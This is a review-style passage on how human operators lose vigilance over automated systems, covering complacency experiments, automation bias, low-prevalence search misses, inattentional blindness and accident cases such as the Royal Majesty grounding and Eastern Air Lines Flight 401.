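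This is useful evidence because the participants were pilots doing something close to their real work. It also casts doubt on the common argument that automation frees people to think ahead. But a simulator crash hurts no one, so pilots may let their minds wander more than they would with passengers on board. The results also depend on what pilots were willing and able to report about their own thoughts.

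Gouraud and colleagues argue that theories treating vigilance as hard, draining work do not explain why minds wander more under automation, because someone whose mental resources are stretched should have little left for daydreaming. Resource control theory, however, does predict wandering thoughts.

Mind wandering might also explain how a brief lapse grows into a long one. In Smallwood and his colleagues' cascading model of inattention, people whose minds wander take in less of what is in front of them and so understand it less well. Material they don't understand then holds their attention less, and their minds wander further. For example, an operator who misses a small change in one valve may find the next few readings puzzling, stop trying to make sense of them and drift off again. Evidence for the model includes studies of reading, in which people understood less and reacted less to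 difficult passages when their minds wandered. It is uncertain whether the same happens to operators watching a control panel, since a panel may make sense even to someone who has missed the last few minutes.

### Low arousal, better alternatives and deliberate coping

The oldest explanation for this restlessness is that people try to keep their arousal near a comfortable level. When it falls because a system is quiet, they look for something to raise it. A phone, an argument or a needless search can all do this, which explains why people respond to boredom in such different ways. One of Hart's participants fell asleep for nearly half an hour, which also suggests that arousal was low in at least some of them.

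But Hart did not measure arousal, and one result fits the explanation badly. Mastracchio and colleagues report that reaction times to events in the mission generally decreased over the four hours. Growing drowsiness should have slowed the operators' reactions, and so should shrinking capacity, which Hart used to explain some slow reactions. Practice may have offset these effects, though so few events in four hours gave the operators little practice.

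Operators may also turn away because something else is more worthwhile, as in the opportunity-cost explanation of the vigilance decrement. Hart's operators had homework to do and friends to message, and they gained little from watching vehicles move slowly across a map. In 2020, Ralph and colleagues found that people were more likely to use other media during an easy, boring task than during a demanding one. This fits the opportunity-cost explanation, since people give up less by looking away from an easy task, but the same result would be expected if low arousal were the cause.

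The two explanations differ over what should keep people watching. If the problem is low arousal, anything stimulating should help, even if it has nothing to do with the job. If operators are weighing watching against other activities, a stimulating distraction should draw them away, and they will watch more only if watching becomes more valuable or the alternatives become less so. The students in Mkrtchyan and colleagues' study also had phones, laptops and snacks, but hardly turned to them. They earned $200 a session instead of $125, but their pay did not depend on how well they watched, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

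Part of the fall from 44 to 12 percent may come from how the researchers classified the videos. Hart counted people as distracted if they browsed the internet on the spare screen without looking back. Mkrtchyan and colleagues counted them as distracted only if they were not in a position to see the mission, for instance because they had turned their chair around. Mkrtchyan and colleagues also pointed a camera at each student, whereas Hart had filmed all three people with one. People may well behave better when they know a camera is pointing at them.

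The explanation most flattering to operators is that they look for stimulation deliberately, to cope with boredom. According to Bhana, Fisher distinguishes two ways of coping with boredom at work. People can force themselves back to the task, perhaps by setting goals, or they can look for more stimulation. Hart's winner seems to have done the former and her second-best performer the latter. Gouraud and colleagues note that mind wandering can also be intentional and may help people bear boredom. But coping implies some control over when attention leaves the task and returns. The second-best performer seems to have had that control, whereas the operator who fell asleep presumably did not. When Mkrtchyan and colleagues played chimes to prompt students to switch their attention back and forth, the chimes made no significant difference to the students' scores.

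Of the three explanations, the appeal of better alternatives probably accounts for most of the time Hart's operators spent on phones and homework. It explains the extra clicking less well, unless the prize and the hidden targets made searching seem worthwhile. Low arousal remains a plausible explanation for people on long night shifts, but these experiments didn't include any such shifts.

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) contrasts two views of the vigilance decrement. Hancock claims that psychologists largely create it themselves, while Warm and his colleagues hold that automation makes a decline more likely, however good the display is, because it turns operators from controllers into monitors. Hart's operators had far more freedom than people in a typical vigilance experiment, and their attention to the task still fell. This favors Warm's view a little, although Hart designed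 her mission to be boring.

### Who gets bored

Psychologists distinguish the state of being bored from boredom proneness, a lasting tendency to become bored. They usually measure the tendency with the Boredom Proneness Scale, a 28-item questionnaire that Farmer and Sundberg published in 1986. People's scores are fairly consistent from one week to the next.

Vigilance experiments provide some of the evidence that boredom-proneness scores matter. In one by Kass and colleagues, which Bhana describes, the performance of boredom-prone people fell much sooner than that of others. Cheyne, Carriere and Smilek found that boredom-prone people reported more lapses of attention and memory. The correlation between boredom proneness and attention problems was 0.33, so proneness accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Mkrtchyan and colleagues found no significant link between boredom proneness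 and performance on their missions, and their best and worst performers were equally prone to boredom. But with only nine people, a correlation would have had to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

Bhana surveyed 273 airline pilots and found that those more prone to boredom also reported more complacent habits with automation. Bhana concluded that boredom proneness affects complacency, but a survey can't establish that. The pilots rated themselves on both in one questionnaire, and Bhana had written the complacency questions. Pilots who are frank about getting bored may also be frank about bad habits, so the two scores could rise together even if boredom proneness had no effect on complacency.

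Other researchers have reported that men and extroverts are more prone to boredom, perhaps because they depend more on outside stimulation. Hart's experiment can't settle such questions. People who played video games at least weekly did worse at destroying hostile targets, which she attributed to their being used to constant stimulation, but only about ten of the operators played that often. Six of her eight best performers were not gamers, but two-thirds of all the operators weren't either, so five or six would be expected by chance. Four of the 11 women and four of the 19 men finished in the top eight, a gap that one or two different results would have removed. Six of the eight had military experience, compared with 43 percent of all participants. This difference looks more promising, but Hart compared the top performers on many characteristics, so one was likely to stand out by luck.

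Experience with the particular job may matter as much as personality. Drory found that long-haul truck drivers were more bored if they had driven the same route repeatedly, and other studies have found more boredom among employees who have been in a job longer. Most of the experiments use newcomers, so they may understate how bored experienced operators get. Even the students in Mkrtchyan and colleagues' experiment directed less of their attention at the task over time, from about 70 percent in the first four-hour session to 58 percent in the second. Several said they knew the system better by then and didn't have to watch it as much to be satisfied that the mission was going well.

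## Why reliable automation gets checked less

Watching a system less because it has been running well can be sensible. Researchers call it complacency when an operator checks automation less than the situation calls for. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of aircraft incidents, instead used the word for a state of mind, self-satisfaction based on an unjustified belief that all is well. This attitude doesn't always match how much an operator checks, because a self-satisfied operator may still check often out of habit and an anxious one may be too busy to check. Many experiments on complacency have measured only how many failures people caught, not their attitude or their checking.

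### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested a total of 40 people on a flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described an experiment with 24 adults that appears to be the first of these two.

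Each person had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the center of a window, and they pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level. They also watched four temperature and pressure gauges with help from automation. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one gauge's pointer shifted away from its normal position. Usually the automation detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice the pointer and press a key. If they didn't, the program reset the gauge ten seconds after the fault began.

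The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched every ten minutes for others.

| Condition | Faults the automation caught, out of 16 | Failures left to the person in ten minutes | Failures in the first 100 minutes |
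|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 (87.5%) | 2 | 20 |
| Constant, low | 9 (56.25%) | 7 | 70 |
| Variable | 9 and 14 by turns | 7 and 2 by turns | 45 |

The constant and variable groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes, but the variable group did significantly better in every block after that. Overall, the variable group caught about 82 percent of the failures, and the constant group caught about 33 percent. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers shut the automation off, so people had to find every fault themselves. The constant group improved but still missed more faults than the variable group.

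Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several other explanations for why the variable group caught more failures. The two groups had been equally good at finding faults by hand, and they responded equally fast. The variable group's joystick and fuel scores were no worse, so its members did not seem to have neglected their other work.

However, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose automation failed twice in ten minutes did about as badly as people whose automation failed seven times, which surprised the researchers. So the experiment shows that people check automation less when its reliability is constant, but it doesn't show that they check it less when its reliability is high. If the groups were of equal size, only six people worked at each constant level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability. Even the more reliable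 automation failed once every five minutes on average, a rate no airline would tolerate.

The researchers had predicted the effect of constancy from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and similar encounters later strengthen that view. They don't form a settled view of automation that keeps changing.

The simulation may also have contributed by not telling people when they missed a failure. The gauge went back to normal, so the less people looked, the more reliable the automation would have seemed. If someone using the low-reliability automation noticed only a third of its failures, in ten minutes they would see it correct nine faults and miss about two. It would appear to catch 79 percent of faults, when it really caught 56 percent. To someone who also noticed a third of its failures, the high-reliability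 automation would appear to catch 95 percent.

In the second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the joystick and fuel tasks. People then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So the gauges were easy enough to read, and the constant-reliability group's earlier misses must have had something to do with the other tasks.

This makes complacency look like a problem of busy people, so it is harder to use it to explain failures on a quiet watch, when the operator has no joystick task. But Hart's operators, who had almost nothing to do, brought out their homework and phones. These may compete with the gauges for attention in much the same way as a joystick task, though the 1993 experiments did not test that.

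### One failure in half an hour

Real automation fails rarely, so Molloy and Parasuraman had people watch for a single failure in a 30-minute session. Some had a simple task, some had only a complex task, and some had the complex task along with others. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) reports that, among people with the simple task and those with several tasks, more detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People with only the complex task did equally well early and late.

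Detection got worse on the simple task even though there were no competing tasks, so competition for attention can't explain that decline. It looks more like an ordinary vigilance decrement. Perhaps the complex task was interesting enough to hold people's attention when they had nothing else to do, but not when they had other work. If so, an operator with either too much or too little to do can stop checking and miss the same fault.

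Each session gave the researchers only one yes-or-no result, so they couldn't separate sensitivity from the response criterion. Someone who had watched the automation work perfectly for 25 minutes may have seen the fault and not believed it.

### How uneventful spells build the habit

Parasuraman and Manzey tried to fit these findings into one model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). The model also covers automation bias, in which people rely on an automated aid's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for themselves.

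The model starts with a person's tendency to rely on the automation. This tendency depends partly on how much of the job the automation does, how reliable it has been, and how consistent that reliability has been. It also depends on the person's attitude to technology and trust in their own abilities. People don't always act on this tendency, and someone who thinks highly of an autopilot may still check it every few minutes.

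Whether people who are inclined to rely on automation check it less depends on the situation. When other tasks compete for their attention, they shift it to those tasks from the readings that would reveal a failure. Tiredness and low motivation also make checking less likely. People may check less as a deliberate policy or without noticing, but either way they know less about the process than they did.

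As long as the automation works, checking it less does no harm, and the operator gets more of the other work done. This strengthens the tendency to rely on the automation, so the operator starts the next spell checking it a little less. Parasuraman and Manzey also include an opposite loop, in which a failure with visible consequences makes the operator more wary. With very reliable automation, the first loop may run for years before the second one starts.

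An operator who kept count of faults would behave similarly. If one of the first ten checks turns up a fault, faults seem to turn up in 1 check out of 10. After another 90 checks with no fault, the figure is 1 in 100, and a second fault raises it only to about 1 in 50. This is rational, but the operator can count only the failures they notice. If a failure does no immediate harm and nobody sees it, the operator counts that period as one in which the automation worked.

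The habit may not require any particular attitude either. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect, as well as the effects of variable reliability, task complexity and occasionally handing control back to the operator. The result doesn't prove that people learn the same way, but because the network has no self-satisfaction, it weakens the case for treating complacency as a character flaw.

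Parasuraman and Manzey report that both experts and novices show complacency, and that simple practice does not overcome it. This fits the 1992 experiment, in which people in the constant group kept missing failures through four sessions. Their own model predicts roughly the same result, since practice with automation that nearly always works mostly gives people more stretches without a failure. The finding is therefore weak evidence about training in which instructors make the automation fail on purpose.

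Their claim that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once is more open to dispute. Other researchers, including Hockey and Sauer, study how tired people save effort by lowering their standards. On that view, a bored, tired operator with only one task might also rely on the automation because checking it takes effort. The single-failure experiment gives this some support, since detection fell on the simple task too.

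### Whether rare checking is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures do not prove complacency. The best policy for reliable automation can be to check it rarely and miss some failures, so researchers should call operators complacent only if they look less often than an ideal observer would. To know that, researchers have to record where operators look and work out where they should have looked.

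The objection is fairly strong when applied to the 1993 experiments. A fault stayed on the screen for only ten seconds. If people looked at the gauges at regular intervals and every look caught any fault in progress, someone who looked every 12 seconds would catch about 82 percent of the faults, and someone who looked every 30 seconds would catch about 33 percent. Looking at the gauges twice a minute while steering and pumping fuel does not seem complacent when the experimenter has said to focus on those two tasks.

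How often participants should have looked depends on how bad a missed failure was compared with the trouble of looking. The more reliable automation had two ten-second failures in every 600 seconds, so a look at a random moment had a 1 in 30 chance of finding one. With the less reliable automation, the chance was about 1 in 9. If missing a failure was more than 30 times as bad as the trouble of a look, everyone should have looked every ten seconds, which would have caught every failure. Nobody should have looked at all if it was less than about nine times as bad. The automation's reliability affects the best policy only between those two values. The instructions did not specify how much a missed failure mattered, so nobody can say which policy was right.

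*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a fuller attempt to set a standard. The model scores how efficiently people divide their attention in a flight simulation of this kind, and it can be compared with data from earlier experiments. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than this strategy, which seems to support the charge of complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less so.

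That is a problem for the complacency account, though the conclusion depends on the penalties the modelers chose. The simple rule for checking intervals sets longer gaps between checks for reliable automation, so an analyst using that rule could justify behavior that counts as poor monitoring under this model.

It is easier to set a standard for checking when the operator has a definite claim to verify. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey set one for 24 people running a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person had to look up to confirm each diagnosis. People generally looked up too few, though those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training looked up more than those who had only been told that it might. This is better evidence of complacency than any count of missed failures, because the researchers measured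 the checking itself. But looking up every necessary reading is the right standard only if avoiding a wrong diagnosis is worth the time the checking takes.

Moray and Inagaki also disliked the blame that the word "complacency" carries. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, they suggest that so-called complacent behavior "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Investigators use the word freely. According to Aerossurance, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 percent of them. A label that fits so many cases does little to explain any one of them. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed asking instead whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. That seems more useful, because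 the two call for different remedies.

### When the effect is strong or weak

If reliance grows with every uneventful spell, it should grow least when the automation makes frequent, obvious mistakes. Wohleber and his colleagues tested something close to this with 131 students, who each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In one task the students counted green diamonds on an aerial image, and in another they decided whether the automation had marked the right tanks as targets. The automation always recommended an answer, which the student had 20 or 30 seconds to confirm or change. Its advice was right 86.7 percent of the time for one group and 60 percent for the other.

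The students accepted the better advice much more often, as they should have. In the tank task they accepted less advice as they tired, though Wohleber and his colleagues had expected them to accept more to save effort. At the start they agreed with the automation more often than it was right, and by the end they agreed less often than it was right. With the less reliable automation, their accuracy on the tanks held up for about 45 minutes and then fell for an hour. It recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because the students could see the drones nearing the end of their routes.

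The researchers suggest that judging the automation's advice is itself a task, and that tired people stopped doing it. If so, fatigue can make people use automation less even when it would help them. But whether students accepted the advice doesn't show whether they checked it, since they may have counted every diamond before confirming a recommendation or guessed when rejecting one. After 45 minutes the students also left more images unopened, equally so with good and bad automation, so fatigue is a more likely cause than trust.

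The drone simulation also lacked most of the conditions that seem to produce complacency. The students rated their workload at only 32 to 40 out of 100, so other tasks didn't compete much for their attention. The automation was wrong at least one time in eight, and it could not proceed without an answer, so the students had to keep returning to it. Operators don't have to do this with a control system that runs by itself for months.

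How much the automation does also matters. In 2014, Onnasch and her colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments to compare degrees of automation. A machine with a low degree of automation might gather and analyze information for the operator, while one with a high degree might also choose an action and carry it out. More automation improved performance while everything worked and somewhat reduced workload. But it also reduced people's understanding of what was going on and worsened performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analyzing information to selecting actions.

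One explanation is that operators who still have to choose the action must look at the situation first, whereas looking becomes optional once the machine chooses. But Onnasch and her colleagues compared performance and understanding, and did not measure how often people checked. Some of the harm may have come from rusty skills or from the difficulty of taking over a process in an unfamiliar state, both of which Bainbridge had described. The comparison therefore supports a warning to designers more strongly than it supports a claim about complacency.

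### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On June 9, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. About 34 hours later it ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island, with 1,509 people aboard. It was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board traced the error to the GPS receiver's antenna cable, which came loose in the first hour or so of the voyage. Without a signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position and the ship's heading and speed, without accounting for wind or current. The receiver gave a short, faint alarm and from then on showed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters.

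The autopilot steered by the receiver's positions but was not designed to recognize the receiver's change of mode. It would have raised an alarm if those positions had differed much from its own dead-reckoned estimate, but the receiver was now dead reckoning too, so the two agreed. The ship drifted off course by about half a mile an hour, too slowly for anyone to feel.

The officers did plot the ship's position on a chart every hour, and it always fell on the planned track because they took it from the same receiver that was guiding the autopilot. The bridge also had a working Loran-C receiver, which used radio signals from land, but the officers regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not compare the two. Each hourly plot must have looked like further proof that the system worked, so the loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model could run even though the officers were checking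 on schedule.

On the last evening, several signs indicated that the ship was in the wrong place. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected one and took it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but it marked a wreck. The second officer, who took over at eight, never saw the next buoy, but when the master asked, he said that he had. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several red lights high above the water, and later blue and white water ahead. None of this led the second officer to check the position by other means, and the ship ran aground at 10:25 p.m.

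The Board named the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system as a probable cause. It also named the cruise line's failure to train them properly, the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw and heard. Moray and Inagaki's objection partly applies here, since a receiver that signals its own failure with a brief beep and a few small letters is poorly designed. But the objection doesn't excuse the officers, because comparing the GPS position with the Loran-C position would have taken only a minute or two. With more than 1,500 people aboard, that check would have been worth doing even if the GPS had failed only once in many years.

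## How operators miss cues or attend to the wrong information

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* missed their error in several ways, from leaving a backup receiver unchecked to disregarding their lookouts. These failures have different remedies, so it isn't useful to call them all inattention. A louder alarm may help an operator who is looking elsewhere, but it does little for one who has seen the warning and doesn't believe it.

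An operator can fail to look at a cue, look at it without noticing it, or notice it and dismiss it. They can also become so absorbed in one problem that they don't notice another getting worse. Eye trackers can show whether someone looked at a cue, but to tell whether the person failed to notice it or dismissed it, researchers have to rely on what the person says or does afterward.

### Rare signals and unfinished searches

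SEEV and its extension for noticing explain why operators neglect a quiet display, but people also fail to look at parts of a display they are searching. Radiologists miss as many as 30 percent of cancers, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, and in more than a third of those cases they never looked at the area around the cancer. One possible reason is that most scans contain no cancer.

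Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people in a laboratory search cluttered pictures of overlapping, half-transparent objects for a tool. People missed a much larger share of the tools when few pictures contained one, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent in such experiments, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

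Most of the people in these experiments were novices, but experts show the effect too. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how well specialists found the same breast cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 30 percent when the cases were mixed into ordinary clinical work, and 12 percent in a test session where cancers were common. The difficulty of the cancers can't explain the gap, but other differences between a test session and a working day could also contribute to it.

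The effect may be even stronger for the rarest targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The two groups contained different items, so some of the gap could reflect differences in how easy the items were to see.

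The two main explanations are that searchers may adopt a stricter response criterion or may give up sooner and never inspect the target. Wolfe and Van Wert's dual-threshold model includes both. In principle, the two affect false alarms differently. Suppose a searcher who inspects every object in a picture finds 90 percent of targets and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the pictures without one.

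| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search, usual criterion | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Full search, stricter criterion | 0.63 | 0.013 | 2.56 | 0.95 |
| Search stops after 70% of the objects | 0.63 | 0.07 | 1.81 | 0.57 |

Hits fall to 63 percent whether the searcher adopts a stricter criterion or stops early. The stricter criterion almost eliminates false alarms, while early stopping removes only about three in ten, because the searcher is still just as likely to mistake each object they inspect for a target. Early stopping therefore lowers d' as well as raising c.

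Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a very large shift toward a stricter criterion when targets were rare, about 1.8 standard deviations. The change in sensitivity was 0.13 and could easily have been due to chance. By the reasoning in the table, this pattern suggests that early stopping is not the whole explanation. But that reasoning only holds if people inspect objects in random order, and the analysis did not measure when anyone stopped searching. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

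Eye-movement evidence instead suggests that people miss targets because they search incompletely. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites Peltier and Becker's finding that most errors occur when people answer "absent" without having inspected the target. People also spend less time on each object when targets are rare, as *No stone unturned* notes. Rarity therefore probably makes people both more reluctant to report a target and hastier in searching, but nobody has settled how much each contributes.

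Some laboratory misses are slips. People who have pressed "absent" many times in a row press it again too quickly, and they catch the mistake if the experimenter lets them correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute misses of rare targets primarily to mind wandering in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 members of the public, who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of displays. Mind wandering could make people stop searching early, so this explanation doesn't necessarily conflict with the others.

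Monitoring a system has no natural end, unlike searching an X-ray, so the criterion may matter more in a control room. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also argues that early quitting does not explain the effect in dynamic search. Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the shift in criterion. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and operators seldom get feedback that quickly.

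### Looking without noticing

People can also miss something large and obvious that they weren't expecting, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed people a 75-second film of two teams, one in white and one in black, passing basketballs. Each viewer counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players, staying in view for five seconds.

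The researchers analyzed answers from 192 people, almost all undergraduates, and found that 46 percent had missed the event. In half the films, the researchers had superimposed separate recordings, so the players looked transparent. In the ordinary films, which recorded everyone together, 33 percent still missed it. The table gives the percentage who missed it in these ordinary films, with 12 people in each cell.

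| Event and team watched | Counting all passes | Counting bounce and aerial passes separately |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla, white team | 58 | 50 |
| Gorilla, black team | 17 | 42 |
| Umbrella, white team | 0 | 17 |
| Umbrella, black team | 42 | 42 |

In "Gorillas in Our Midst" (Simons and Chabris, 1999), people watched films of two basketball teams and counted one team's passes while something unexpected happened, such as a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the game. One viewer changes the result for a single condition by about eight percentage points, so those individual results are rough. Across all the films, people missed more of the unexpected events when the counting was harder (55 percent against 36 percent). They also missed the gorilla much more often while watching the team in white (73 percent) than while watching the team in black (42 percent). An operator looking for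 one kind of fault may similarly overlook another that looks quite different.

Viewers who did not report the gorilla are unlikely to have seen it and then forgotten it. In an earlier experiment, Becklen and Cervone showed a similar film in which a woman with an umbrella crossed the screen. When they stopped the film while she was halfway across, leaving viewers no time to forget her, only 7 percent reported her. When they stopped it just after she had left, 33 percent did.

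Simons and Chabris did not track eye movements, so they couldn't show directly that people had looked at the gorilla. They pointed out that it crossed the path of the ball, which viewers had to follow. Simons writes in *But Did You See the Gorilla?* that some people looked right at the gorilla.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe provided better evidence in 2013, and it came from experts. They asked 24 radiologists to search stacks of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into some of the slides. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* recounts that 20 of the 24 radiologists, or 83 percent, missed it. None of the novices who did the same task noticed it. Eye tracking showed that most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at its location.

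A radiologist who fails to report a gorilla may still be good at finding disease, since a gorilla has no medical meaning. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes similar studies in which some of the unexpected objects were medically important, such as a large breast mass. In a 1989 simulator study by Haines, which Simons and Chabris mention, some pilots landing with flight information projected onto the windshield also failed to notice an aircraft blocking the runway.

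Expertise has no consistent effect on inattentional blindness. Skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in the film, but *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues that expertise can also make the blindness worse. Experts may notice more because a familiar task leaves them attention to spare, or less because they have learned to ignore whatever is normally irrelevant to it.

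"Blindness" may also be too strong a word. Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, reports evidence that people retain some awareness of objects they don't knowingly see. If so, some viewers who say they saw nothing may have had a faint impression and not trusted it. This matters for theories of perception, but an operator with only a faint impression of a fault is unlikely to act on it.

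People in these experiments had a demanding task, so the results apply better to an operator who is reading a message or trying to fix a fault they have just found than to one who has nothing to do.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of December 29, 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people aboard was approaching Miami when the green light that should have confirmed its nose wheel was down and locked failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and tried to find out what was wrong. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), the only fault was that both bulbs in the indicator had burned out.

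| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 min 8 s | The captain tells the first officer to engage the autopilot |
| 4 min 48 s | A slight downward movement begins, and the aircraft loses 100 feet before recovering |
| 2 min 40 s | The first of several reductions in engine power |
| 1 min 34 s | A half-second chime signals that the aircraft is 250 feet off its selected altitude |
| 32 s | An air traffic controller asks how things are going |
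| 7 s | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |

The captain may have leaned on the control wheel as he turned to send the second officer below to inspect the nose gear. A gentle push was enough to switch off altitude hold. The autopilot then kept the nose at a steady angle but no longer maintained the aircraft's altitude. The only direct signs of the change were that a light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the panels. The investigators believed that one or both pilots later reduced power to correct the airspeed without checking the other instruments.

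Meanwhile, the first officer had removed the indicator light's cover and jammed it while putting it back. He and the captain spent more than two minutes discussing how it might fit. A maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit joined the second officer below. The aircraft flew into the Everglades, and 101 people died, two of them more than a week later.

The NTSB named the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes as the probable cause, and attributed it to their preoccupation with the light. Its investigators also considered whether the captain's brain tumor had narrowed his peripheral vision. His family, friends and fellow pilots had seen no sign of this, and the investigators concluded that the tumor had not contributed.

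They also concluded that the crew did not hear the chime. Nobody mentions it on the recording, and nobody corrected the altitude. This is strong evidence that the chime had no effect, but the recording can't show whether the pilots failed to notice it or heard it and dismissed it.

The crew were experts, and the captain had flown nearly 30,000 hours, though only 280 of them in this type of aircraft. Company policy kept pilots from using the autopilot mode that the aircraft had switched to, so they had little chance to learn how easily a light push could change its course. The design and the policy were partly responsible, but any of the main flight instruments would have shown the descent.

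Studies of radiologists provide more systematic evidence of this fixation. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reports that noticing one abnormality in an image can make a radiologist less likely to notice others. In 2010, Simons found something similar with a second film, whose viewers were so intent on spotting the gorilla that they missed other unexpected events. A real fault may be particularly absorbing for an operator because it finally gives them something to do.

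### The reading the controller discounted

The Miami controller saw on his radar display that Flight 401 had descended to 900 feet. A few seconds later, he called to ask how things were "comin' along out there". The crew answered that they wanted to turn back to the airport, and he cleared them to turn.

The controller testified that he had no doubt about the aircraft's safety. Brief errors in the displayed altitude were common, and he would have needed more than one sweep of the radar to confirm a real change. He said he called because the flight was nearing the edge of his airspace. He was also handling five other flights, and no procedure required him to warn crews that they were too close to the ground.

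His experience gave him good reason to set a strict criterion. If most alarming readings are false, a controller who acts on all of them will mostly interrupt crews who are in no danger. But asking a crew to confirm its altitude takes only a few seconds, and a crash is far worse than a brief interruption. The question he asked didn't mention altitude, so the crew could answer it without looking at an altimeter. The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration consider procedures for helping crews when a controller notices a marked change in altitude.

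### Silent aids and wrong advice

The controller trusted his display too little, but people who rely on automated aids often trust them too much. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues, who divide automation bias errors into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows an aid's wrong advice.

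Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both kinds of error in 1999 by giving students a simulated flight task. Some students had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. When it failed to flag an event, these students were more likely to miss it than students without the computer. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and instruments that were always correct.

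*Black Box Warning* quotes a conclusion by Skitka and her colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both experts and novices make these errors. Adding a second person may not help much either. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

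*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured the two kinds of error separately among 120 medical students in their last two years of training. The students prescribed drugs for nine simulated patients, sometimes with software that warned of possible mistakes.

| Scenario | Change in missed errors with correct software | Change in missed errors with incorrect software | False warnings accepted |
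|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | −38.3% | +33.3% | 65.8% |
| Simple, with an interruption | −46.6% | +24.5% | 53.5% |
| Complex | −39.2% | +26.7% | 51.7% |

The changes are relative to having no software, so the students did worse with a faulty checker than with none. They presumably searched less carefully because they expected a warning. Complex scenarios did not make them more likely to accept false warnings, which counts somewhat against the idea that people defer to automation mainly because they are overloaded.

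Experienced professionals also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
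|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't isolate the harm of bad advice, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column. A fairer comparison would include ratings made with no suggestion.

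In an experiment described in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an aid's recommended maneuver on 75.3 percent of the trials in which it was correct and 56.6 percent of those in which it was wrong. They evidently detected some of the errors but still followed most of the bad advice.

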